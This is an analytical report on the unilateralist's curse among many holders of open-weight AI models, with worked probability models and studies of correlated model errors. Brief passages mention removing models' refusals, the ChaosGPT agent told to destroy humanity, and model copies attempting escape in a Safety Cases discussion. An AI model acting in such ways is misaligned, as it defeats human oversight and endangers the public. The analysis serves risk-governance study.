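# The unilateralist's curse among thousands of holders of research-capable AI models

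## What is the unilateralist's curse, and why does the least cautious judgment prevail?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for an action to happen more often than it should when any one of several well-meaning people can take it alone. Each person judges the action separately, some overestimate its value, and only one of those people needs to act for it to happen. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of the problem and examples from science, journalism and diplomacy. The same reasoning applies to artificial intelligence whenever a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because everyone with a copy can decide separately what to do with it.

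One of their cases is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier in Australia who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England in 1859. He reportedly said that a few of them "could do little harm" and might provide a touch of home and some hunting. Many other people could have imported rabbits too. Settlers had kept domestic breeds since 1788, but those had spread only locally, according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*. Austin's wild rabbits spread across the continent, helped by mild winters that let them breed all year. *Rooting Out Invasive Species* puts their numbers in the millions within a decade. They ate native plants that had evolved to grow slowly, and the parched topsoil began to erode.

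Austin had some grounds for his judgment, since seventy years of tame rabbits had brought no disaster. But he was wrong, and because he needed nobody's agreement, his judgment alone decided the outcome. The case is an imperfect illustration because his motives were partly private, as he wanted something to shoot, and because Bostrom and colleagues do not say whether any of his neighbours had considered releasing rabbits and decided against it.

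Another of their cases involves people with better motives. Until the late 1970s, it seems, only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep the mechanism secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that this secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, so they pieced the mechanism together and printed it. They had considered that this would help countries that wanted the bomb, but judged that the benefit was larger. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether they were mistaken. Either way, the four governments' restraint kept the mechanism secret only until someone else could work it out.

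### Open weights and automated AI research

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, produced by training. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Many companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Customers send requests over the internet, and the company runs the model and returns the answers. The company can therefore see what customers ask for, and it can refuse a request, close an account, quickly add a filter or withdraw the model.

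An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) are examples. A holder, meaning a person or organisation that has a copy and can run it, does not have to tell the developer anything. The holder can train the model further on new data, or train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can release a better version but cannot recall the old copies. Holders do face practical limits, because the largest models need expensive hardware and many developers publish the weights without the training data and code. Licences may forbid certain uses, but they restrain only holders who choose to comply or who can be found and sued.

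The curse depends on who decides whether to allow a dangerous use of a model. A company that sells access makes that decision once for all its customers, perhaps badly, but after it publishes the weights, every holder makes the decision separately.

The decisions that could matter most concern AI research itself. This research is a cycle of having an idea, designing an experiment to test it, running the experiment on a cluster of chips and analysing the results, which suggest further ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines automation as AI carrying out any part of this cycle. Automation by this definition ranges from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to a company handing the whole cycle to teams of AI agents.

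*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists over sixty tasks that make up the work of a leading AI company and rates how much of each one AI can do, from 0 to 5. At 0 the AI adds nothing. At 3 it does large chunks of the task under close human direction, at 4 it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Automated AI research, in the sense that matters for the curse, means AI systems doing most of the work of improving AI, which would roughly correspond to most tasks rating 4 or 5 on Epoch's scale.

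Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an example of such work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an open research problem to a group of agents, programs that use a model to act over many steps without a person directing each one. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

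By August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development on Epoch's scale, up from 1% in March, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026). None of the work that the company measured was fully autonomous. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then spent 11 weeks examining the effect on the company's pace. It found that on well-defined tasks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The doubling is uncertain, since different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October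 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If the trend continues to its end, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same, with little human direction. Anthropic writes that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, reached the same conclusion in September and reported critics' view that the change so far is mostly automated coding. Others think it is closer. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of progress, and the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that the threshold has already been met.

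All these figures come from a company that keeps its weights closed. Open-weight models might reach automated AI research only shortly after the closed laboratories do (a near-tie), but the figures do not show that they will. This possibility is the reason to examine the curse in detail. In a near-tie, any holder with enough computing power, not just a few closed laboratories, could start an unsupervised research run or publish a discovery that makes powerful models much cheaper to train, and the consequences would affect everybody.

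### How one misjudgment settles the matter

Bostrom and colleagues model N actors who are each considering the same step, called an initiative. The initiative has a true value V\* for everyone taken together, which is positive if it makes the world better off and negative if it makes the world worse off. Nobody knows V\*, but each actor has an estimate equal to V\* plus an error d. The errors are random and independent of one another, and F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. The actors all want what is best for everyone. They are also naive, meaning that each acts whenever their own estimate is positive.

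Now let the initiative be harmful, so that V\* is below zero. An actor wrongly approves of it if V\* + d is greater than zero, which means that d has to be greater than −V\*. The probability of that is

p = 1 − F(−V\*).

The actor therefore holds back with probability 1 − p. The harm stays away only if all N actors hold back, and because their errors are independent, the probability of that is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. In every other case at least one of them acts. So the probability that the harmful initiative goes ahead is

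P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V\*)^N.

The worked example in the paper sets V\* at −1 and draws the errors from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the harm is about as large as a typical error in estimating it. The probability p that a single actor goes ahead is then 15.9%, which means that one actor would decide correctly about five times in six. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead rises to 29% with two actors and 49.9% with four (Bostrom and colleagues say that four actors take it past 50%, which is slightly too high). With five actors it is 57.8%, so five fairly good judges together do worse than a coin toss.

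The probability P that someone goes ahead depends heavily on the size of the harm. If V\* is −2, at least one of five actors goes ahead only 11% of the time, because an error that large is rare. If V\* is −0.5, the figure is 84%. For five actors, the expected damage (the harm multiplied by its probability) is greatest near V\* = −1. All five usually reject worse ideas, and milder ones do little harm when someone acts on them. Doubling the typical error has the same effect on P as halving the harm, because only their ratio matters. The curse is therefore strongest where people find the consequences hard to judge, as they surely do with a new kind of AI research.

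Errors of excessive caution don't offset errors of excessive optimism, even though each actor is equally prone to both. When an initiative is good, with V\* at +1, each actor wrongly rejects it 15.9% of the time, but the world loses the benefit only if all five reject it, which happens about once in ten thousand cases. One actor's excessive caution therefore does almost no harm, because another will go ahead, but the other actors' caution can't stop an overly optimistic actor from pursuing a bad initiative.

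The probability P also keeps rising as the group grows. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, prove that P approaches 1 unless errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it. In that case, F(−V\*) equals 1 and nobody makes a bad enough mistake, however many actors there are. Some ideas may be so plainly terrible that this holds for every well-meaning person. Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, and whether errors in human judgment have one is an empirical question.

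The derivation doesn't assume that any actor is selfish, reckless or foolish, or that actors are generally too optimistic. General optimism would make things worse, but it is a separate problem because it would mislead even an actor deciding alone. General caution reduces the problem without removing it. If all five actors in the example underestimated the initiative's value by a further 1 on average, P would fall from 58% to 11%, but it would still rise with each additional actor. According to the 2013 version, excessive caution in individuals and the curse in the group may roughly cancel out in an intermediate range, but this is rare.

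### Auctions and juries

Economists have long known a close relative of the problem, the winner's curse. Several bidders compete for something whose value is uncertain, and the one with the highest estimate wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner overpays. For example, suppose five oil companies each bid their own estimate for a field worth $100 million. If their errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $10 million, the winning bid will average about $111.6 million. A sixth bidder would raise that average.

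Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse has the same basic structure as the winner's curse but differs in the actors' aims. A bidder wants a good bargain for the firm, which bears any loss, while a unilateralist wants to do good for everyone, and everyone bears the loss. That difference probably affects how easily the actors can learn from mistakes. A company that keeps overpaying for oil fields will see it in its accounts, and a rational bidder can allow for the effect by bidding less. Someone who takes a single irreversible step on behalf of the whole world has no past results to learn from.

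The comparison with juries is more surprising, because the same assumptions lead to the opposite result. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority voting. If each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and they err independently, then the larger the group, the more likely the majority is to be right. This is one of the standard arguments for trusting groups over individuals. The actors in the worked example meet both conditions, and each is right 84% of the time. The table shows how they fare under each rule when V\* is −1.

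| Number of actors | A majority wrongly favours the initiative | At least one actor wrongly goes ahead | Average error of the most optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 40.4% | +0.85 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 57.8% | +1.16 |

The same five well-intentioned people, with the same information, go ahead with a harmful initiative 3% of the time if they vote and 58% of the time if each is free to act alone. Adding judges makes the average estimate more accurate because their errors offset one another, but it makes the highest estimate less accurate because each new judge is another chance of a large overestimate. With five people, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 above the true value, enough to make an initiative worth −1 look slightly beneficial to someone. When anyone can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether the initiative goes ahead, so the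 least cautious judgment prevails. Differences in risk tolerance add to the effect, because the person most willing to accept risk will act on a lower estimate.

Wide access to a technology gets more people thinking about its dangers, which is a common argument in its favor. Whether that helps depends on the rule that determines how their opinions lead to an outcome.

### Blocking, and steps that one can undo

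When each actor has the power to stop an action, the mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, and the most pessimistic judgment prevails. A treaty may need every signatory to ratify it, for example, and any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. If all five voted honestly for the common good, with the errors assumed in the worked example, a resolution worth +1 to the world would meet at least one veto 58% of the time. This figure does not estimate how the Council behaves, since real vetoes often serve national interests, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. It does show that requiring unanimity to prevent rash action can also block beneficial action.

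The initiative doesn't have to be irreversible either. Irreversibility makes the problem worse, as it did with the rabbits, but reversing an error still takes effort, and the damage may be done before anyone notices. Bostrom and colleagues add that actors who disagree may end up undoing each other's work. Releasing model weights on the internet is closer to the rabbit case, because even if a developer deletes the original file within minutes, copies will already exist elsewhere.

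### What the result depends on

The derivation rests on several assumptions, and the curse weakens or disappears where one of them fails.

A situation is unilateralist only when each actor can take the step, or block it, whatever the others do. If a step needs a laboratory's chips, a regulator's licence and a cloud provider's consent, a single enthusiast cannot take it, and P falls steeply. Holding a copy of a model therefore does not by itself put someone in a unilateralist situation for everything the model could do.

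The curse also requires that the action affect everyone, and that its effect be much the same whoever acts. If a holder's failed experiment harms only that holder, there may be many failures but no curse, and the rest of the world learns from them. The second condition holds well for a leaked secret but less well for a research project, whose outcome may depend on how careful the holder is.

The most doubtful assumption is that the actors' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed report and made exactly the same error, they would act as one, and P would stay at 15.9% however many there were. Most real groups fall between full independence and identical errors. If the five actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, so that half of the variation is shared, P is about 41%. That is well below the 58% for independent errors but still more than twice the figure for one actor,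 so the curse does not require full independence. Shared errors are also dangerous in a different way, because when all the actors make the same mistake, none of them objects and a vote would not prevent it.

Finally, the formula applies only to actors who follow their own judgment. It doesn't cover someone who leaves the decision to a vote, a law or a respected colleague, or someone who grows more careful after asking why nobody else has acted yet. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people deliberately do something similar under a "principle of conformity", acting alone less often, by enough to cancel the curse. The 58% figure applies only when nobody defers or adjusts in these ways.

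### Why a race is a different problem

Discussions of AI competition usually concern a different mechanism, a race for private gain. Competitors in such a race may agree that the overall result is harmful and still continue, because whoever stops loses ground to those who don't. Anthropic reasoned along these lines in June 2026, when it called for a verifiable way for laboratories in several countries to slow down together. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company argued that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads. That argument holds even if every laboratory has estimated the danger correctly.

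If all the actors learned the initiative's true value, the curse would end, because a well-meaning person who knows that V\* is −1 no longer wants to go ahead. This would change little in a race, because the competitors already knew the value. Removing the private gain (prizes, profits or a lead to protect) would stop the race, but the initiative would still go ahead 58% of the time with the five well-meaning actors in the worked example. Better evidence and franker exchange of opinions therefore help with the curse, while a race calls for an agreement or a penalty that changes what the competitors stand to gain.

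Outside a thought experiment, altruistic and selfish motives tend to be mixed. A start-up that holds a capable model may sincerely believe that its research run will benefit the world and also hope to profit from it. If each of the five actors adds a private benefit of 0.5 to their honest estimate of an initiative worth −1, the formula gives each a 31% chance of going ahead instead of 16%. The chance that at least one of them does rises from 58% to 84%.

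## What changes when a few laboratories become thousands of holders?

Five actors could stand for the leading closed laboratories. In a near-tie, thousands of holders might be able to take the same steps. The formula from Bostrom and colleagues, P = 1 − F(−V\*)^N, gives the effect of that increase. The calculations below are original to this report. They use 5,000 actors as a round number, because the number of holders who could really take a step depends on the step and the hardware it needs. One unit of value is again the size of a typical error of judgment. The table gives the chance that at least one naive actor goes ahead.

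| True value V\* | 5 actors | 50 actors | 500 actors | 5,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −1 | 58% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 11% | 68% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −3 | 0.7% | 6.5% | 49% | 99.9% |
| −4 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 15% |

An initiative worth −3 is so bad that a single actor approves of it in only one of 741 cases. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 0.7% among five actors and 99.9% among 5,000. On average, about seven of the 5,000 will approve, and any one of them can go ahead even though the other 4,993 or so judge correctly.

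Groups are easier to compare by the true value at which there is a 50% chance that somebody acts. This value is about −1.1 for five actors and about −3.6 for 5,000.

Additional actors matter most for initiatives that nearly everyone can see are bad, and hardly matter for mildly bad ones. If an initiative is worth −0.5, at least one of five actors goes ahead 84% of the time, so another 4,995 actors can add at most 16 percentage points. A laboratory that publishes a mildly harmful result and says that somebody else would have done so anyway is therefore probably right, even when there are few other actors. For an initiative worth −3, the same claim would be false with five actors but true with 5,000.

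The expected damage rises too. With five actors, it peaks at 0.58, for an idea with V\* near −1. With 5,000, it peaks at about 3.1, more than five times as high, for a much worse idea with V\* near −3.2.

### How fast the largest error grows

Going from five actors to 5,000 multiplies the group by a thousand but moves the coin-toss value by only 2.5 units. The shift is small because the bell curve has thin tails, so large errors become rare at an accelerating rate. An overestimate of more than one unit happens once in 6 judgments, of more than two units once in 44, of more than three once in 741 and of more than four once in about 32,000. Each further unit therefore takes a larger multiple of actors. The coin-toss value reaches −1 with four actors, −2 with 30, −3 with about 510 and −4 with about 22,000. In large groups, its distance from zero grows very slowly, roughly with the square root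 of the logarithm of N.

This is mildly reassuring, since even a very large group of well-meaning people would almost never carry out a catastrophic idea. At V\* = −6, the chance that at least one of 5,000 actors would do so is about 1 in 200,000.

But this reassurance depends on errors having thin tails. Suppose instead that they follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard fat-tailed curve, scaled so that its standard deviation is still one. Most errors are slightly smaller than under the bell curve, but a few are much larger. The coin-toss value for five actors is −0.8, a little better than under the bell curve. For 5,000 actors it is −11.5, and an initiative worth −6 goes ahead 99% of the time. Each tenfold increase in a large group roughly doubles the harm at the coin-toss value, whereas under the bell curve it adds about half a unit.

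Nobody has measured how errors in judgment about new AI research are distributed. A bell curve is the natural assumption when an error is the sum of many small, unrelated slips, but someone who has misunderstood how a system works can be wrong by almost any amount. With a new technology, such misunderstandings are probably more common than small slips. If so, the figures in the table are too low for the worst initiatives.

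### When holders make the same mistakes

All these figures are for actors whose errors are independent, but Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in the notes to their 2013 version that real actors are likely to share some information. The next table shows the results for 5,000 actors with bell-curve errors when part of each error is common to all of them. As before, the correlation is the share of the variation that is common.

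| Correlation of errors | Coin-toss value | Chance that someone acts at V\* = −3 | Independent actors with the same coin-toss value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.6 | 99.9% | 5,000 |
| 0.2 | −3.3 | 70% | about 1,300 |
| 0.4 | −2.8 | 41% | about 310 |
| 0.8 | −1.6 | 7% | 13 or 14 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the 5,000 holders behave like 13 or 14 independent ones, and the chance that at least one takes a step worth −3 falls from near certainty to about 7%. That is still ten times the chance with five independent actors. Moderate correlation helps much less, and at 0.2 the curse is nearly as strong as with no correlation.

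Which row is realistic depends on how much the holders' errors overlap. Holders read the same papers and follow the same benchmarks, and many will ask an AI model what it thinks of their plans. If the models make the same mistakes, consulting different ones does little to make the holders' errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures, which suggests that the overlap may grow as models improve.

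Several groups have since measured how independent the opinions in a panel of models are. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families a thousand pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine together provided about as much information as two independent voters. By the same measure, ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent voters across three sets of questions. Choosing only one model from each family did not help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

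Larger panels do little better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models provided about two effective votes by the same measure. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, reports 2.6 effective votes from 21 combinations of model and prompt, with a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

Judging a research step is more like forecasting than labelling sentences or products, and models' errors may overlap more in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical among human forecasters. The 0.77 figure probably overstates the overlap, because each error is measured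 against the same outcome, so a surprising outcome makes all the forecasters wrong in the same direction. Spiro suggests that the models agree because their makers train them on much the same internet text, adjust them with similar human feedback and use similar architectures.

These studies measure models, but a holder is a person or an organisation that may ignore a model's advice. Spiro also looked for traces of the models' errors in the Metaculus community's forecasts after ChatGPT appeared, and found none beyond what the community and the models would both have learned from events. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the community was much more accurate than the models, so its members had little reason to defer to them. Less expert users may rely on the models more. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that using AI in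 science can change the conclusions that scientists draw, and cites several studies in which people who write with AI come to write alike, even when they use models from different companies. The correlation among holders is probably between 0.2 and 0.8. It would be highest if holders let copies of the same open-weight model decide which experiments to run.

The curse persists when 5,000 holders rely on the same few models, although Kohli's result might suggest that they amount to only two or three people. The formula for effective votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation, measures how well errors cancel in an average or a vote. With a correlation of 0.4, 5,000 holders have 2.5 effective votes, but in the table they are as likely to produce a rash act as about 310 independent holders. More voters soon stop helping because an average cannot remove the error they share.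 A rash act depends on the least cautious holder, and the part of the error that differs between holders still pushes the highest estimate up as the group grows.

Correlated errors also make actors more likely to be wrong together. If the initiative's true value, V\*, is −1 and 5,000 actors err independently, a majority will almost never favour it. With a correlation of 0.8, a majority favours it about 13% of the time. In Kohli's experiment, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case on average. When all nine agreed on an answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

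A holder who consults several models would not notice an error they all share. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a panel looks the same whether it is unanimously right or unanimously wrong, and that correlated errors can make unanimous mistakes more common than people expect. People tend to follow a panel that agrees. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants predicted facts about other people, such as their income, with advice from several AIs. When all five advisers agreed, participants followed them and did well, because the advisers were usually right. Participants with the same habit would be misled when the advisers shared an error.

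### When holders accept different risks

Two holders may agree about the likely effects of an experiment and still disagree about whether to run it, because one of them accepts a larger chance of harm for the same benefit. To include this, give each actor i a threshold tᵢ, so that the actor goes ahead when

V\* + dᵢ > tᵢ.

A naive actor's threshold is zero. A cautious actor has a positive threshold and waits for an initiative that looks clearly good. An actor with an unusually high risk tolerance has a negative threshold and will take a step that most people, given the same evidence, would call harmful.

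If thresholds follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of one, people differ as much in risk tolerance as in their errors. Each actor's decision then depends on the difference dᵢ − tᵢ, which has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The coin-toss value moves from −1.1 to −1.6 for five actors and from −3.6 to −5.1 for 5,000, so the same variety in attitudes shifts it three times as far for the large group. Thousands of holders will include someone who is both unusually mistaken and unusually bold. At a value of −5.1, the actor who goes ahead will typically have overestimated the initiative by about 2.6 units and have a threshold about 2.6 units below the average.

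The median holder matters very little here. If every holder became one unit more cautious, the coin-toss value for 5,000 holders would rise from −5.1 to −4.1, which is still worse than when they all had a threshold of zero. If instead the more cautious half committed to never acting, the median would shift a great deal but the outcome would hardly change, because almost none of the holders who might take such a bad step are in that half.

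Differences in risk tolerance also limit what better information can achieve. If all 5,000 holders trusted the same model completely, they might all make exactly the same error. They would then act as one person if they shared a common threshold, but with the varied thresholds the coin-toss value is about −3.7, almost the same as for 5,000 independent judgments.

In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2015) studies a case in which nobody makes an error and people differ only in what they want. The case is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. He cites estimates that this would cost around eight billion dollars a year, which one medium-sized economy could afford alone. Weitzman calls the problem a "free-driver" externality, in which anyone can afford to act, everyone has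 to live with the result, and too much gets done. It is the opposite of the free-rider problem in cutting greenhouse gases, where everybody waits for others to pay and too little gets done.

In his model each nation i has a preferred amount of cooling, xᵢ, and chooses how much to spray. A nation that wants more than the others have provided simply adds to it, and a nation that wants less cannot take any away. The amount that the world gets is therefore

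ỹ = max xᵢ,

the largest amount that any nation wants. Weitzman calls this nation the dominant free driver, and every nation that wanted less loses by the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues have a similar hypothetical case, in which nineteen of twenty nations decide against such a scheme and the twentieth cools the planet anyway. In their version the twentieth may simply have misjudged the common good. Weitzman's nations each know what suits them, and the most eager one still decides for all.

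His model also shows how far the free driver's choice can be from the best result. Weitzman assumes that a unit of excess cooling hurts a person more than a unit of missing cooling does, three times as much in his illustration. The total loss is then smallest at the level that a quarter of the world's people think is enough or too much. A rule requiring a three-quarters majority for any increase would lead to that level. If preferred amounts ran evenly from 0 to 100, for example, the best level would be 25, but the free driver would set it at 100. Weitzman adds that even the free driver's choice might be better for the world than no cooling at all.

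The result depends on others being unable to reverse the act. Weitzman assumes they can't, because counteracting the particles would be difficult, and writes that the outcome would be undefined if anyone could easily undo the cooling. A published discovery is irreversible because nobody can make people forget it. An unsupervised research run is irreversible only if it produces something that survives after somebody stops the run. A large run is also expensive, and high costs would reduce the number of potential free drivers.

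### Reckless and hostile holders

Some people may not care about the common good at all. Suppose that one actor in 1,000 would take the step whatever its value. The chance that a group contains at least one such actor is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 0.5% for five actors and 99.3% for 5,000. The arithmetic is the same as in the unilateralist's curse, although the curse involves only well-meaning actors. The consequence is worse because the chance does not depend on the step's value, V\*, and so is as high for a catastrophic step as for a mildly harmful one. Neither better evidence nor an upper limit on honest mistakes would lower it.

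The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At one in 10,000, the chance among 5,000 holders is 39%, and at one in 100,000 it is 5%. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists several motives for releasing a dangerous AI on purpose, including a wish to do harm, a belief in accelerating technology and a conviction that AIs deserve the same freedoms as people. People with the last two motives may mean well, and they fit better in the threshold model, as people with extremely low thresholds.

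A holder may be willing to act but unable to. The same work recalls ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody told to "destroy humanity" a month after GPT-4 came out. It collected material on nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter. A willing person had appeared almost at once, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which argues that one person releasing a capable agent without safeguards would be enough for a loss of control, describes such attempts so far as impotent. A calculation for real holders should count only the willing ones who also have the skill and computing power.

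### When most holders hold back

Suppose that 99% of the 5,000 holders promise not to take a certain kind of step and keep the promise, leaving fifty who have not promised. This partial restraint would be very effective if whether people promise has nothing to do with what they think of the initiative. The fifty would then be a random sample, and the chance that somebody acts at V\* = −3 would fall from 99.9% to about 6.5%.

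But people who refuse to promise are unlikely to be a random sample. At V\* = −3, about seven of the 5,000 wrongly approve of the initiative. If the fifty who refuse are the ones with the highest estimates, they include all seven, and the chance that someone acts does not fall at all, because the promise binds only people who were not going to act.

The truth is probably in between. Suppose that the most optimistic 1% of holders refuse to promise, and that a holder's general optimism about AI has a correlation of 0.5 with their error about the initiative in question. The chance is then about 77%, so even a moderate link between optimism and refusal removes most of the benefit.

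Bostrom and colleagues discuss a small version of this problem, in which four of five nations agree to vote on a project and respect the result, while the fifth intends to go ahead regardless. They ask whether it would be fair to let the fifth nation vote. It matters more for the outcome that the nation most likely to refuse to be bound by the vote is the one that most wants the project. Malicious holders are the extreme case, because no voluntary promise would stop any of them.

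### How long until somebody acts

The calculations so far assume that each holder decides only once, but a holder who decides against a step in March can take it in June. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, another case in Bostrom and colleagues, realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

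Suppose that each actor has a 0.1% chance per month of taking the step. With five actors, the first act will come after 200 months on average, or nearly 17 years. With 5,000, it will come after about six days. Each actor's monthly chance would have to be only about 1 in 430,000 for there to be an even chance that none of the 5,000 acts within five years. Seventeen years could be long enough to develop a defence or learn that the danger was imaginary, but six days is hardly long enough to notice the problem.

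This arithmetic treats each attempt as independent, as though nobody learned from the earlier ones. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to how developers could show that an AI system is safe, raises this objection about a company running many copies of a model. A naive estimate would give each copy an independent chance p of causing a disaster and put the total risk at 1 − (1 − p)^n. But if one copy tried to escape and failed, the developer would watch the others more closely, or even shut them down. The risk is then the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one.

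Suppose that 10% of attempts succeed, somebody catches 30%, and the rest fail unnoticed. If the first caught attempt stops all further attempts, the total risk cannot exceed 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%, however many actors there are. Under the naive formula, disaster would be nearly certain in a large group. Failed attempts may also dissuade holders who were about to try the same thing.

The objection is weaker for open weights, because no developer can switch off the copies that holders already have. Governments, cloud companies, people building defences and the holders themselves would have to respond, and that would take time. If it took three months, and if the 0.1% is the monthly chance of an attempt, the 5,000 holders would make about 15 more attempts. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 78%. With five actors, the chance of another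 attempt in those three months would be about 1.5%. Some steps also leave no time for a warning, because a dangerous discovery is out as soon as one holder publishes it.

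## Which steps could one holder take for everyone, and how many holders could take them?

The figure of 5,000 actors is far too high for some steps and possibly too low for others. Anyone who has downloaded a model can post an altered copy, but very few people can afford to train a better one. The table compares four steps that holders might consider.

| Step | Is one holder enough? | Can anyone undo it? | Computing needed |
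|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing an algorithmic advance | Yes | No | None to publish, possibly a lot to discover and test |
| Distributing a model without its safeguards | Yes | No, once others have copies | Little |
| Running an unsupervised research loop | Yes, if rich enough | Yes, until something leaves the holder's machines | Probably a great deal |
| Releasing an autonomous agent | Yes | Usually, while someone can switch off every copy | Enough to keep the model running |

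### Publishing an advance

An algorithmic advance is a better method of training or running models. Cotra mentions that Anthropic has sometimes called such methods "compute multipliers", because a method that gets twice as much out of every chip is about as useful as having twice as many chips.

Publishing such a method fits the curse best. One person can do it in an afternoon, after which anyone with enough chips can use the method and nobody can withdraw it. The consequences do not depend on how careful that person was.

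Anthropic evidently thinks that information of this kind would help others. METR quotes the company as saying that it redacted so much of the assessment of its research to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Any company would keep such things from its competitors, so the redactions don't prove that Anthropic considers publication dangerous.

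People can already take this step without open weights. Staff at closed laboratories could leak unpublished advances, and academics publish new methods all the time. A near-tie would add people who can find advances with a model's help and have no employer, contract or cautious colleague to hold them back.

It is uncertain how many of those people would find anything important. Methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, as did the method that Anthropic's agents discovered for supervising a stronger model. A holder with a few chips can publish a promising idea but can't easily check that it works at the scale where it would matter. Many such posts would be harmless because the ideas are wrong, but a reader with a larger cluster can test them and find the ones that work.

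### Distributing an altered model

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that training away a model's refusals takes little money or expertise, and that thousands of versions without safeguards are already available on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

Someone has already taken this step for those models, so one more altered copy changes almost nothing. But with each new release, the first holder to post an altered version decides for every other holder, including those who wanted to keep the safeguards.

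The harm from removing a model's refusals depends on what the model can already do, because removing them adds no new capabilities, and somebody still has to misuse the model. The true value V\* of this step is therefore probably near zero for a weak model and falls as models become more capable. If a developer has kept all dangerous material out of the training data, a holder has to add that knowledge, which takes more data, skill and computing power than removing refusals.

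### Running a research loop or releasing an agent

In an unsupervised research loop, agents propose changes to a model, test them, keep the ones that work and continue with the improved model, while nobody checks the results. A holder can start such a loop without asking anyone. Most failures would affect only that holder. For example, the agents might spend the whole budget without improving anything.

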